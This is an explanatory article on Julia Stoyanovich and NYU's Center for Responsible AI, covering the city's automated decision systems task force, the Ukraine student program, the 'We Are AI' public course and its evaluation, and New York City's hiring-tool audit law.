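# Julia Stoyanovich and NYU's Center for Responsible AI

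## Stoyanovich, the center and what they mean by responsible AI

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies how organizations collect, prepare and use data about people. She directs NYU's Center for Responsible AI, which she founded in 2020 with Steven Kuyan, a colleague at the Tandon School of Engineering. The center does research on artificial intelligence, advises governments and teaches non-specialists. Much of her public work has been in New York City, where she served on a task force about the city government's software, testified on the bill that became the city's law on automated hiring tools, and developed a public course, "We Are AI", with Queens Public Library.

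Stoyanovich emigrated from Russia as a child, according to Matthews (2023), an article about her work with Ukrainian students. She earned her first degree at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and her doctorate in computer science at Columbia. NYU Center for Data Science's *Julia Stoyanovich* lists a joint post in engineering and data science, and a 2025 Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers. Her field is data management, which covers storing, combining, cleaning and querying data. The grants listed in NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich* include one for querying networks that change over time and one for the foundations of "responsible data management", which she led with partners at three other universities. She came to study fairness through her work on databases, and this has shaped her view of where problems with AI begin.

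### From "Data, Responsibly" to a definition

The center grew out of a project, "Data, Responsibly". Stoyanovich told its history in Government Technology's *Comic Book Bridges Gap Around Education in AI, Ethics*. She and the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul first used the name in 2015, for a manifesto in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. In 2016 they and two colleagues ran a seminar under the same name at Dagstuhl, a retreat in Germany for computer scientists, and began drafting a research agenda. Bill Howe and H. V. Jagadish joined that year, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research in computing, paid for work on concrete problems, mostly in cities.

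Along the way she came to think that technology was, as she said in the same interview, "in some sense, the easy part of the puzzle". The harder part is teaching people what data and software can and cannot do, and what to do when a technical fix fails or does not suit the problem. So the project took on policy and education, and the center was its next stage.

The center uses "responsible AI" to mean designing, building and using AI so that society benefits and people keep its risks under control. The center's *Welcome to the Center for Responsible AI at New York University* adds fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for human values, along with the aim that people should be able to "understand, control and take responsibility for AI-assisted decisions". The *Center for Responsible AI Brochure* has similar wording but refers to minimizing the risk of harm, which is more demanding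 than controlling it. Neither text sets a limit on how much risk a responsible system may leave. The definition is a statement of aims, and nobody could use it to determine whether a particular program is responsible.

The reason to start from data is that a model depends on what people did to the data before it reached the model. Somebody chose which records to collect, filled in missing values, merged tables and decided how to represent a person's age or job, and an inspection that begins with the model misses those steps. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* reports an example that Stoyanovich gave to government statisticians in 2026. A user asks an AI system about a country's economic growth and gets a confident answer that mixes old and new releases, ignores later revisions and drops the margin of uncertainty. The statistical office may have done its job properly, but the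 context was lost between the office and the user.

Her group's research follows the same line. One of the center's recent papers presents a suite of tests for methods that fill in missing data. Another finds that the way inputs are represented affects the explanations produced by SHAP, a popular technique that explains a model's output by assigning each input a share of the credit. Beyond data, the center also works on choosing between models and on a safeguard that acts on a language model while it is running.

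### The city's task force

Stoyanovich's first major role in public policy came before the center existed, when Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed her in May 2018 to a New York City task force on city agencies' use of automated decision systems. These systems are software that processes data about people and makes, or helps to make, decisions that affect them, such as matching children to schools or flagging benefits claims for review. Local Law 49 of 2018 had ordered the mayor to convene the task force, the first of its kind in the United States. Its 20 members were officials from the police, the schools and other departments, along with academics and civil rights advocates.

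The law, which New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reprints in full, asked for recommendations on six matters:

- which systems need oversight;
- how a person affected by a decision can get an explanation of it;
- how the city can find out whether a system disproportionately affects people by race, age, gender, disability or another listed trait;
- what the city should do for people whom such a system harms;
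- how the public can learn what each system does;
- whether the city can feasibly archive the systems and their data.

The third item concerns disparate impact, the legal term for when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one protected group more than another. A program can have a disparate impact without any data on race, for example if it relies on home addresses in a segregated city. The law did not require the city to follow the task force's recommendations, or to disclose information that was proprietary or that might interfere with policing.

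Eleven months in, two members complained to the City Council: Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, of Microsoft Research and Cornell, who studies fairness in machine learning. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) said that members had asked many times for information about the systems in use and had received none: "To date, the City has not identified even a single system." The day before the hearing, the city suggested for the first time that it might provide two examples, but gave no date. Officials had cited privacy and security. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these concerns were real, but argued that members could weigh them only if they knew the facts about actual systems.

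They also described "ADS Cards", forms that task force members had designed to collect specific details about a system from its developers and operators. The cards drew on academic research that included Stoyanovich's own "nutritional label", a short standard disclosure modeled on food labels. At the start of 2019 the city had the task force drop the cards, for reasons that the two said remained unclear. They asked the Council to press the city for information and, if it refused, to give members the legal power to demand it. They also asked the Council to allow more time if necessary and to supervise the task force more closely. *Open Algorithms Law* (Haven and Selbst, 2019), testimony given the same day for the research institute Data & Society, also called for access to details of the systems in use.

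The city partly relented. By the time the task force reported in November 2019, members had reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. According to the report, some members had resisted because the law defined an automated decision system so broadly that a clerk adding up a column in a spreadsheet might be using one. They doubted that anyone could say which tools to review, or which of them the city could lawfully show. The task force argued for months over a narrower definition but never agreed on one. Instead, it chose criteria for prioritizing systems, such as how complex a system is and how much it can affect a person's liberty or finances.

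On that basis, the task force recommended a central office to guide agencies, public information about the highest-priority systems, a single portal for questions, and an internal process to compare outcomes and errors across groups of people. Members disagreed about whether the office should have enforcement powers, so the report left those powers out. Some members wanted detailed disclosures, but the report only gave examples of what agencies might disclose.

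Two months later, the New York Civil Liberties Union complained in testimony that the report offered little information about how the city used these systems (NYCLU, 2020). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, judged that the task force "fell short of its mandate". NYU's profile is more positive and credits Stoyanovich with helping to lay the groundwork for local AI governance. She has since said, in NYU Tandon's *Why it's so hard to regulate algorithms*, "We don't actually know where government entities or businesses use these systems".

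The city's later actions mostly support the critics. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, but his successor, Eric Adams, discontinued it in 2022, according to City & State (2023), a magazine on New York politics. In 2023, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited four agencies and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. His office issued a follow-up dated August 27, 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, and still had to write requirements for approving AI tools, define acceptable uses, and set up procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias.

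The follow-up also found progress. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, the city had by then adopted definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun to assess risks. It also publishes a yearly list of algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 list was the longest yet. This is a real improvement on April 2019, when task force members could not get the name of a single system. But agencies decide for themselves what to report, the list remains incomplete, and residents have no formal process for raising concerns. The 2018 mandate included both public information and a remedy for harm. The Council has since passed another law, which required an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. As of about the start of September, City Hall had budgeted six positions for the office and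 announced little else.

### Three lines of work, and who pays for them

The center divides its work into research, policy and education. The research covers data engineering, fairness, privacy, and ways to explain what a system did. Stoyanovich has continued to brief officials since the task force. She has testified to Congress and spoken at the United Nations, and in May 2025 she gave New York State legislators and their staff an introduction to AI. That same month the center co-hosted a three-day event on AI and peace with the UN's disarmament office and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict. The education work includes university courses, training for government employees and the "We Are AI" course. The center also has partnerships in South Korea, Australia and Canada.

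Little information about funding is public. The brochure lists the NSF, the Simons Foundation, Pivotal Ventures and Meta among the funders of Stoyanovich's research, without amounts or dates, and advertises consulting and customized workshops for organizations. In July 2025 she and a Tandon colleague, Ludovic Righetti, won a grant from the NSF's program on ethical and responsible research. Meta's support is notable because the center advises governments on rules that would bind companies like Meta. Without figures, an outsider cannot judge how much the center depends on that support.

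### RAI for Ukraine

The center's best-documented program is a remote research program for Ukrainian students of computing. Stoyanovich and Yaroslav Prytula, dean of applied sciences at the Ukrainian Catholic University (UCU) in Lviv, set it up after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it started on June 20, 2022. In NYU Tandon (2022), she said it aimed to let students continue their studies during the war and, in the long run, to help the country rebuild and strengthen its computer science.

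Matthews reports that for the first six-week session, six professors from five universities designed projects, eight graduate students served as mentors, and 18 Ukrainian students took part, with stipends. Tetiana Herasymova, who already held a doctorate in linear algebra, and Nazarii Drushchak, a master's student, worked as a team on whether an algorithm can become fairer by several measures at once without losing accuracy. Using five real datasets, one of them student records from two high schools, they concluded that it can, with a few adjustments and no significant change in performance. Their result is evidence against the common belief that making an algorithm fairer always reduces its accuracy, though five datasets cannot rule out that it sometimes does.

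Later sessions ran for a full term. Students in the fall 2023 session received visiting status at NYU, according to the Sumy State University Library, which advertised the session. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, describes how one of its mathematicians found his group that September. Mentors pitched topics, and about 20 interested students each gave a five-minute introduction. He and two Oxford colleagues took on four of them and met with them online every week.

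Counts in UkraiNet's *Responsible AI for Ukraine* (2025) and dev.ua's *UCU launches Center for Data, AI and Society* show that the program has grown a lot since then.

| | Students | Mentors | Mentors' institutions | Projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 18 | 8, plus 6 professors | 5 | 8 | Matthews |
| July 2025 | over 70 | 48 | 24 | over 40 | UkraiNet |
| 2026 | over 100 | over 70 | 35 | 50 | dev.ua, NYU Tandon |

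By July 2025 the program's projects had led to 17 peer-reviewed papers. That fall the center chose 40 new fellows from nearly 90 applications and added 21 mentors. The papers are the strongest evidence that the program works, because outside reviewers had to accept them. The head counts come from the organizers and their partners, and they don't show how many fellows stayed in research or would have done so without the program. A few clearly did stay, including Herasymova, who became an assistant professor at UCU and helped coordinate the program.

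Drushchak later co-authored the program's most widely publicized study, which is about the war rather than AI. *Estimating the impact of the Russian invasion* (Zakharchenko, Bell, Drushchak and colleagues, 2025) analyzed results from the national exams that Ukrainian universities use for admission, roughly equivalent to the American SAT. It estimated that the invasion displaced about 36,500 of the students who finished school in 2022, or 16%, and that 64% of these went abroad, mainly to Poland, Germany and Czechia. The number of graduating students who took the exam also fell by about 41,500, or 21%, from 2021. Combining the two groups, the study estimated that the war directly affected at least 78,000 school leavers, 34% of that year's total. Young men from rural areas fared especially badly.

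The team could trace the displaced students in that total through the exam data, but it inferred the number of missing students by comparing with the year before, so it had to attribute the whole fall to the war. That is reasonable during a full-scale invasion, but it makes the figure of 41,500 missing students less certain than the count of displaced ones. NYU Tandon's *Four Years of War in Ukraine* adds a forecast that most of those who left the country are unlikely to return. NYU's profile of Stoyanovich calls the paper "a Nature study", but it appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a separate journal from the same publisher.

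UCU is also opening a Center for Data, AI and Society in Lviv, which grew partly out of almost four years of work with NYU. Responsible AI will be among its first subjects. The center's head is Tetiana Zakharchenko, who was first author on the displacement study.

### The New York AI Exchange

On September 26, 2025 the center launched the New York AI Exchange, which Stoyanovich co-directs. It is meant to connect people in the state who teach, study, regulate and use AI. In NYU Tandon's *Greedy Algorithms, Public Goods* she describes it as a networked forum where educators, technologists, policymakers and citizens compare experiences and influence how schools teach AI and how governments regulate it. She thinks experts have no right to decide alone how these systems should operate, and says the choice is "everybody's."

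The idea fits what she learned on the task force, whose public sessions went best when they started from policy areas residents already cared about. So far, though, NYU has published more about the Exchange's purpose than about what it has done. Stoyanovich has taken the same message to other audiences. At a summit on the city's future, she called for independent audits and for communities to have a say in the systems that affect them, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Fairer Future for NYC*.

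## The "We Are AI" course and comics

Stoyanovich argues that the public should help decide how AI operates, which requires people to know enough about it to take part. The center tries to teach them with "We Are AI: Taking Control of Technology," a free course of five meetings, with a comic book for each. It launched the course on May 19, 2021 with Queens Public Library and Peer 2 Peer University (P2PU), a nonprofit that promotes open education.

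In NYU Tandon's *Innovative free course empowers citizens to advocate for ethical AI* (2021), Stoyanovich said that too few citizens were aware of AI's influence on their lives and many did not know these systems existed. She had already told Government Technology that the education gap in universities, companies, government and the general public was perhaps the field's greatest obstacle to progress. In *Responsible AI literacy*, a 2023 article, she and Domínguez Figaredo argued for teaching ordinary people what AI means for society. She has since called for responsible AI to be taught as a civic skill in classrooms, libraries and homes, as NYU Tandon reports, and she wants the city to pay for public education about it.

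Existing courses were of little use for this purpose because most assume students want to become engineers or data scientists. *About This Course*, from NYU's Center for Responsible AI, asks what "the other 99%" should know. Stoyanovich led the work with Eric Corbett, then a postdoctoral researcher at NYU. They wanted to change three beliefs that discourage people from engaging with AI: that it is for computer scientists, that it is too complicated to understand, and that ordinary people can do nothing about it.

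### How a learning circle works

A learning circle is a small group that studies prepared material together, without a teacher. One or two members act as facilitators. They set the schedule, keep time and get people talking, but they do not need to know the subject. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of the course, describes groups of no more than 30 people who join by choice. The course consists of five 90-minute meetings, in person or online, and a group can meet weekly or more often. There is no homework, and participants need no mathematics, programming or knowledge of AI.

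A typical meeting has a warm-up, a video of about ten minutes, an exercise in pairs or small groups, and a full-group discussion. The website offers all the materials, including a glossary and a facilitator guide, without registration. Much of the guidance is practical. The NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Introduction to AI*, for example, suggests that people meeting online hold a pen or a cup up to the camera after they speak, so that everyone can see who is still waiting for a turn.

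Anyone who finishes the course can lead the next group, so the course can spread without the center supplying instructors. The drawback is that a group may have nobody who can correct a misunderstanding.

### From soup to child protection

The first meeting introduces algorithms through cooking. Participants watch a video that uses bread as its example, then each write a recipe for chicken noodle soup and discuss whose is best. No single recipe is best, because a chef, a parent and a café owner may have different priorities, such as taste, nutrition or ease of preparation. The NYU Center for Responsible AI wants learners to notice that they have just done a simple version of a programmer's job, and that code, like a recipe, depends on its author's goals.

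The second meeting explains how modern AI differs from a recipe. A recipe's author writes down every step, whereas a machine-learning program works out a rule from examples. The meeting includes a video about a smart light that learns when to switch on, which covers collecting and labeling data, training, testing and prediction. The NYU Center for Responsible AI had the narrator repeatedly say "we" to stress that people carry out these steps.

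Learners then design a fraud detector for a credit card company, following NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Designing a Classifier*. They choose information that might reveal fraud and write two rules, such as flagging any purchase three times higher than the customer's monthly average. They also explain what errors their rules might make and whom those errors would harm. A rule strict enough to catch every fraud will also block the cards of honest people who are traveling. The exercise teaches this trade-off well, but learners again write the rules by hand and do not try a trained system until the fourth meeting.

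The third meeting, "Who lives, who dies, who decides?", opens with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Module #3* calls it a "can opener". A second video explains that the trolley problem is limited, since real decisions about AI involve uncertainty, many more people, and harms that fall unevenly because of past inequality.

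The group then studies a real death, which *The Ethics Matrix*, from the NYU Center for Responsible AI, presents through an extract from a book by Jack Stilgoe. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The police chief quickly blamed Herzberg. The driver, whose job was to take over if anything went wrong, had been looking down. But federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected an object six seconds before the crash, and that the software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

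Learners fill in a table with the people and companies involved down the side and values such as safety, convenience and accountability across the top. They then discuss who is missing from it, and whether they had any right to speak for those people. In this case, people made the important decisions beforehand, when they chose what the software should look for and who would supervise it. Nobody chose between one death and several, which makes the case a good corrective to the trolley problem.

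The fourth meeting is about bias and uses Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 classification. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through its data or its designers. Technical bias comes from the way the system works, and emergent bias appears once people use it, for instance on a population that its designers did not expect. The center's *Exploring Bias* includes real examples such as Amazon's recruiting tool, which learned from past hiring to prefer men, and Latanya Sweeney's finding that Google searches for African-American-sounding names were more likely to bring up ads suggesting a criminal record.

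Learners then try a hiring tool in the NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*. Stock-Mart, a fictional retailer, has trained the tool on photographs of employees, classing as successful those who never missed a day, stayed at least four years and won at least one promotion. Learners look through the photographs, then sit in front of a webcam to see whether the tool ranks them as a high or low priority for an interview. A picture on the page shows that Corbett, who is Black, was rated 13% higher priority and 87% lower priority. Learners also move around and change the lighting to see whether their own scores shift.

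The facilitator reveals only afterwards that a federal court had found Stock-Mart guilty of discriminating against minorities during the years when it collected the data. White employees had met the criteria more often, so the software learned to associate white skin with success. NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Module #4* explains that the facilitator withholds this history at first because people who face a real system seldom know its history. The exercise is deliberately blatant, since the photographs of successful employees are mostly of white people and the others mostly of people of color. It also teaches a subtler lesson about the criteria, since "Never missed a day of work", for example, could have a disparate impact on people with disabilities.

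For the last meeting, NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Evaluating Automated Decision Systems* tells the story of Nicole and her parent. When Nicole is three, she wanders out of the house at night and a neighbor calls child welfare services. A worker without software would open an investigation, but a tool that scores risk from 1 to 10 gives the family a low score because of its clean record, and nobody investigates. Nine years later, Nicole runs off to a friend's house after an argument, and the tool rates her at high risk, partly because her parent's new partner was once investigated for domestic violence. Because the software spares the family one investigation and contributes to another, the group has a real disagreement to work through. The page links the story to a tool that New York City's children's services use, but Stoyanovich and colleagues call the department in the case fictional,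 and learners should not take the details as a description of the city's system.

The course ends with a list of things people can do next. According to the NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Module #5*, the designers chose not to recommend a political position or an organization to join. In its launch announcement, NYU was less neutral and said the course would empower citizens to advocate for policies that prevent AI's abuses.

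### The comics and a children's story

Stoyanovich makes the comics with Falaah Arif Khan, an artist and data scientist. Their first series, "Data, Responsibly", began with *Mirror, Mirror* (Arif Khan and Stoyanovich, 2020) and continued with *Fairness and Friends*, which they wrote with Eleni Manis. Arif Khan told Government Technology that *Mirror, Mirror* was for everyone, but Stoyanovich said in the same interview that the series was for readers who already knew something about data science. Their 2021 series, "We Are AI", is for the general public. It has one volume for each course meeting and is available in English, Spanish and Ukrainian. The sociologist Mona Sloane co-wrote the third volume, *Who lives, who dies, who decides?* (Stoyanovich, Sloane and Arif Khan, 2021).

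Stoyanovich argues that comics help because AI and ethics are both intimidating, and people need to feel a subject is within reach before they can learn it. She said humor helps with that and also lets the authors be blunt without offending anyone. At least one learner said the drawings made AI "seem not so complicated". But Stoyanovich and colleagues did not measure the comics' effect separately from that of the rest of the course.

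In the first version of the comic *Mirror, Mirror*, screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, spoke the words in the wrong order. The authors fixed this after several rounds of advice from Chancey Fleet. The license lets anyone reuse the comics' panels for noncommercial purposes with credit, but not alter them, so a library abroad would need permission to redraw a scene for its readers.

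Stoyanovich also co-wrote a children's story, *Happy Birthd-AI*. In NYU Tandon's summary, a boy wants to make something for his mother's birthday but lets an AI system take over, and the result is hollow. He then learns to work with the system instead. Stoyanovich used the story to open a February 2026 talk about effort and the pleasure of learning at the United Nations. The story raises the question of what people lose when a machine does something they would have valued doing themselves, which the course mostly leaves aside.

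### The course for future engineers

At NYU, Stoyanovich teaches similar subjects at a technical level in Responsible Data Science, which began in spring 2019. In *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, Stoyanovich (2022) writes that technical students often dismiss ethics courses as a distraction because the courses involve only reading. Her course therefore combines reading with programming. The four parts of the semester-long course cover fairness, the stages that data goes through, data protection, and ways to explain what a system does. Students need some Python and an introductory course in data science or computer science, but no machine learning, because she wants them to consider these questions early.

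For the main project, students work in pairs to audit an automated decision system that someone else built, often for an online data science competition. They study its purpose and data, test its accuracy, fairness and robustness, and judge whether it is fit for use. The public course covers many of the same questions but does not teach anyone to run the tests.

The university course grew from 18 graduate students in 2019 to about 215 graduate and undergraduate students in spring 2022, when it was full. It grew partly because NYU made the undergraduate version a requirement for its new data science degree.

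### Who has taken "We Are AI"

The public course has reached far fewer people, at least in the documented groups. It grew out of online workshops for the Queensbridge housing project in fall 2020, and the team tested it online with Queens librarians in 2021. Stoyanovich dates the first full offering to spring 2022, when she and two NYU colleagues led an in-person group "in slight violation of learning circle protocol". The 2025 paper instead treats everything from spring 2021 as a single first round, which included two small groups of library patrons, one of them led by librarians the team had trained. Neither account gives the number of patrons or any results for them.

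In summer 2023 the team taught 15 librarians and other staff at NYU in person. That fall, two of the librarians led an online course for 26 people at NYU Abu Dhabi, which is the best evidence so far that learners can become facilitators. Others have since volunteered, and Stoyanovich and colleagues report growing demand from universities and community groups, but they describe no later offering. NYU Tandon says a national survey of libraries' work on AI highlighted the Queens course, but it gives no attendance figures.

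### What the surveys found

Participants in the two 2023 groups rated their own understanding of AI out of 10, before and after the course.

| | NYU, summer 2023 | NYU Abu Dhabi, fall 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 26 |
| Answered the first survey | 13 | 21 |
| Answered both surveys | 12 | 18 |
| Published completion rate | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Share of all participants who answered both | 80% | 69% |
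| Average rating before | 4.08 | 4.19 |
| Average rating after | 6.33 | 5.89 |

The published completion rates leave out everyone who skipped the first survey. Of all 41 participants, 30 (73%) answered both surveys. People who lost interest may well have been less likely to respond, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would if everyone had answered.

The fall averages also seem to cover slightly different groups. If everyone gave a whole number, an average of 4.19 is possible with 21 ratings but not with 18, so the "before" figure probably includes three people who did not answer the second survey. Their absence would not account for all of the improvement, because even if all three had rated themselves at zero, the other 18 would still have gained about one point.

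Two-thirds of respondents said the course had improved their understanding substantially or very substantially, and the rest reported at least a moderate improvement. But most still described their grasp of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate, a weak result for a course that spends its first meeting on algorithms. The lack of practice with machine learning in the second meeting may be part of the reason.

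Participants felt they understood more after the course, but they were not tested, so the figures don't measure how much they learned. Most people who spend seven and a half hours on a subject will feel better informed. There was also no control group, so the effect of the course can't be separated from that of the heavy news coverage of ChatGPT in 2023. The participants were also unusual. Of the 41, 24 were librarians and the rest were administrators, designers and technologists, and all had chosen to come. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the course would affect a Queens resident who has never worked at a university. Stoyanovich and colleagues call for more rigorous evaluation of such teaching.

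The surveys give even weaker evidence on whether people came to feel they could do something about AI. Some learners planned to study further, share less personal data or start their own circles, and one had begun to think about regulation. But several asked for "concrete" and "actionable" steps, which the last meeting is supposed to provide. The authors have proposed another module on how citizens can get involved.

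Some learners also wanted more introduction to the videos, and several complained of being with the same people in every small group. While teaching in Abu Dhabi, the team also saw how American the examples were. A child protection agency, for instance, may mean little to people from countries without one. The team plans to keep the cases and add prompts that help people relate them to their own countries.

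The most obvious gap was generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The course's creators had deliberately picked examples in which the setting mattered more than the sophistication of the technology. That reasoning still makes sense for hiring and child protection, but many people now encounter AI through chatbots, and an example about fraud detection does not teach them what to do with a fluent answer that is wrong. In 2025 the team was developing a module on chatbots, with examples from schools and from New York City's chatbot, which had given businesses incorrect legal advice. The center does not appear to have released the module.

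## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

In fall 2020, the center and Queens Public Library ran an online series called "Uncovering Hidden Decisions: AI in Hiring". The organizers advised job seekers, told them about a bill before the City Council, Int 1894-2020, and asked for their views on its audit and disclosure provisions. The bill became Local Law 144 of 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the law made New York City the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

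The Council passed the bill on November 10, 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. It took effect on January 1, 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, had not finished writing the rules. The department had released a first draft in September 2022 and received so many comments that it postponed enforcement to April 2023, as Schmidt and Hendrick (2022) reported in *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool*. It issued a second draft in December 2022 and the final rules on April 6, 2023, and began enforcing the law on July 5.

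### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the final rules, reprinted in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool's role is substantial only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview can therefore fall outside the law.

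Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and repeat this bias audit every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the rules do not require the employer to offer one. These duties fall on the employer even when a vendor built the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

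### The impact ratio

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 180 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 men and 36 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

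The law sets no passing score for an audit. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, so a ratio of 0.67 might well interest a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, confirms that Local Law 144 does not require any action in response to an audit's results. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

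In an example from the rules, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women get an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The ratio is based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median, so one more high score among them would have raised it to 0.44.

Commenting on the first draft, Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out another weakness (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2022). Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail the four-fifths rule although they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% pass it despite a 19-point difference.

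### What Stoyanovich asked for

In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) strongly supported the bill but warned that its audits and disclosures could become "a rubber stamp". She compared hiring software to medicine and bridges, which nobody should offer to the public without knowing that they are safe and that they work. She wanted auditors to check whether a tool picks good candidates better than a coin flip, and whether anyone had tested it on people like New York's applicants. She said auditors should also explain why each feature the tool uses is relevant to the job, since software can pick up chance correlations. She also wanted the city to publish uniform criteria so that employers could compare tools before buying one.

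She testified to the department three more times while it was preparing the rules. Her last statement, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (Stoyanovich, 2023), includes the earlier two, from June and November 2022. In these she pressed the city to look beyond race and sex, particularly at age. Age discrimination had been the most prominent subject in readers' comments on a *New York Times* opinion article about hiring technology that she co-wrote with Alexandra Reeve Givens and Hilke Schellmann in March 2021. She also objected that the rule-making had ignored people with disabilities.

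Her most specific proposal, made in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 and later in her testimony, was a pair of labels that apply her "nutritional label" to hiring. Before applying, an applicant would see a "posting label" briefly summarizing the screening process, and could then ask for an accommodation or opt out of part of it. Anyone the employer turned down would receive a "decision label" showing how their qualifications compared with the requirements and with those of other applicants, and where the system got its information. The applicant could then correct a mistake, contest the decision or take a step such as a certification exam before trying again. NYU Tandon's *Hiring and AI* adds that the labels would also help managers, who often do not know what information their own screening software uses.

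In November 2022 Stoyanovich's main request was that job seekers, employees and their representatives help set the standards for audits and notices. She said vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion, although the law was meant to protect job seekers. She had also asked the city in 2020 and June 2022 to pay for public education about these systems, because people get little use from a disclosure they cannot understand.

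By January 2023, when Stoyanovich testified from an NYU classroom with about 90 of her students, she had made notice to applicants her top priority. The department had concentrated almost entirely on the bias audit, which she considered important but probably not the most important part of the law. A tool that picks applicants at random can do very well in a bias audit, because the audit's impact ratios compare groups and the tool will select about the same share of each. Stoyanovich thought that telling applicants what a tool screens for would "help get at the validity" of its predictions and give them grounds to challenge a decision.

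Her argument is stronger on the second point than on the first. A notice can show that a tool assesses something irrelevant to the job, but not whether the tool measures it accurately. Her own team had found that one personality test's results often changed with the résumé's file format, and that another test gave the same person different results from a LinkedIn profile and a résumé. Finding such faults requires testing the tool, which she wanted auditors to do.

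### Employers, vendors and civil liberties groups

Some of the strongest resistance came from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system affiliated with Stoyanovich's university, which asked the department to consider exempting health care. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and said it could not process them without data analytics. It argued that a ten-day wait before each use of a tool would prolong staff shortages and harm patients.

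HireVue, which sells video interviewing and assessment software, objected to a "one size fits all" law that would hold back useful tools. It pointed out that human interviewers are biased too, and that employers cannot require applicants to state their race or sex, information auditors need. HireVue did not reject audits, but it wanted vendors to be responsible for them. It also wanted each audit to include a plain-language explanation of how the model works and what its limits are, which is close to what Stoyanovich was asking for. Another commenter, Mike Fetzer, suggested removing "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition, so that the law would cover only what people conventionally call AI.

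The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) thought the law fell far short and that the draft rules would weaken it further. It objected mainly to the narrow reading of "substantially", which would let an employer avoid the law by using two automated tools and weighting them equally. Like Stoyanovich, the NYCLU wanted audits to cover age and disability and to examine whether a tool's methods are a scientifically valid way to measure ability to do the job.

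Parity, a company that audits models, supported her point about arbitrary tools. It said vendors had approached it with products based on pseudoscience, and that such a product might look fair simply because it was equally wrong about everyone.

### What the final rules contain

The department kept the narrow definition. It did not exempt hospitals, but its later guidance largely met NYU Langone's objection. An employer can post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for any job it advertises. Hospitals therefore don't have to wait for each vacancy, but this weakens the notices that Stoyanovich cared about most, because applicants learn little from a general notice about how the employer will judge them for a particular job.

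| Stoyanovich's request | Final rules and guidance |
|---|---|
| Audit more kinds of discrimination | Sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these; not age or disability |
| Audit whether the tool works | Not required |
| Use uniform, public criteria | A standard formula, but no set requirements for test data or statistical significance |
| Label before applying | A notice of what the tool assesses, with no standard format |
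| Label after a decision | Not required |
| Involve job seekers in setting standards | Public comments and hearings, but no formal role |
| Pay for public education | No provision |

In January 2023 she testified that it was "problematic" that the law did not cover intersectional discrimination, which affects people because of a combination of traits. This complaint was partly out of date. The examples in the September draft broke down the figures by sex and race together, but the draft did not make clear whether this was mandatory, and Holistic AI, an auditing company, asked about it. The department's December draft, published a month before she testified, required the combined breakdown, and the final rules keep that requirement. Her complaint still holds for combinations that involve age or disability, as in discrimination against older women.

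The department did tighten the rules in other ways. The first draft seemed to let a vendor's or employer's own staff carry out the audit, but the final version forbids this. Auditors must also report how many applicants they left out because their race or sex was unknown. But they may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

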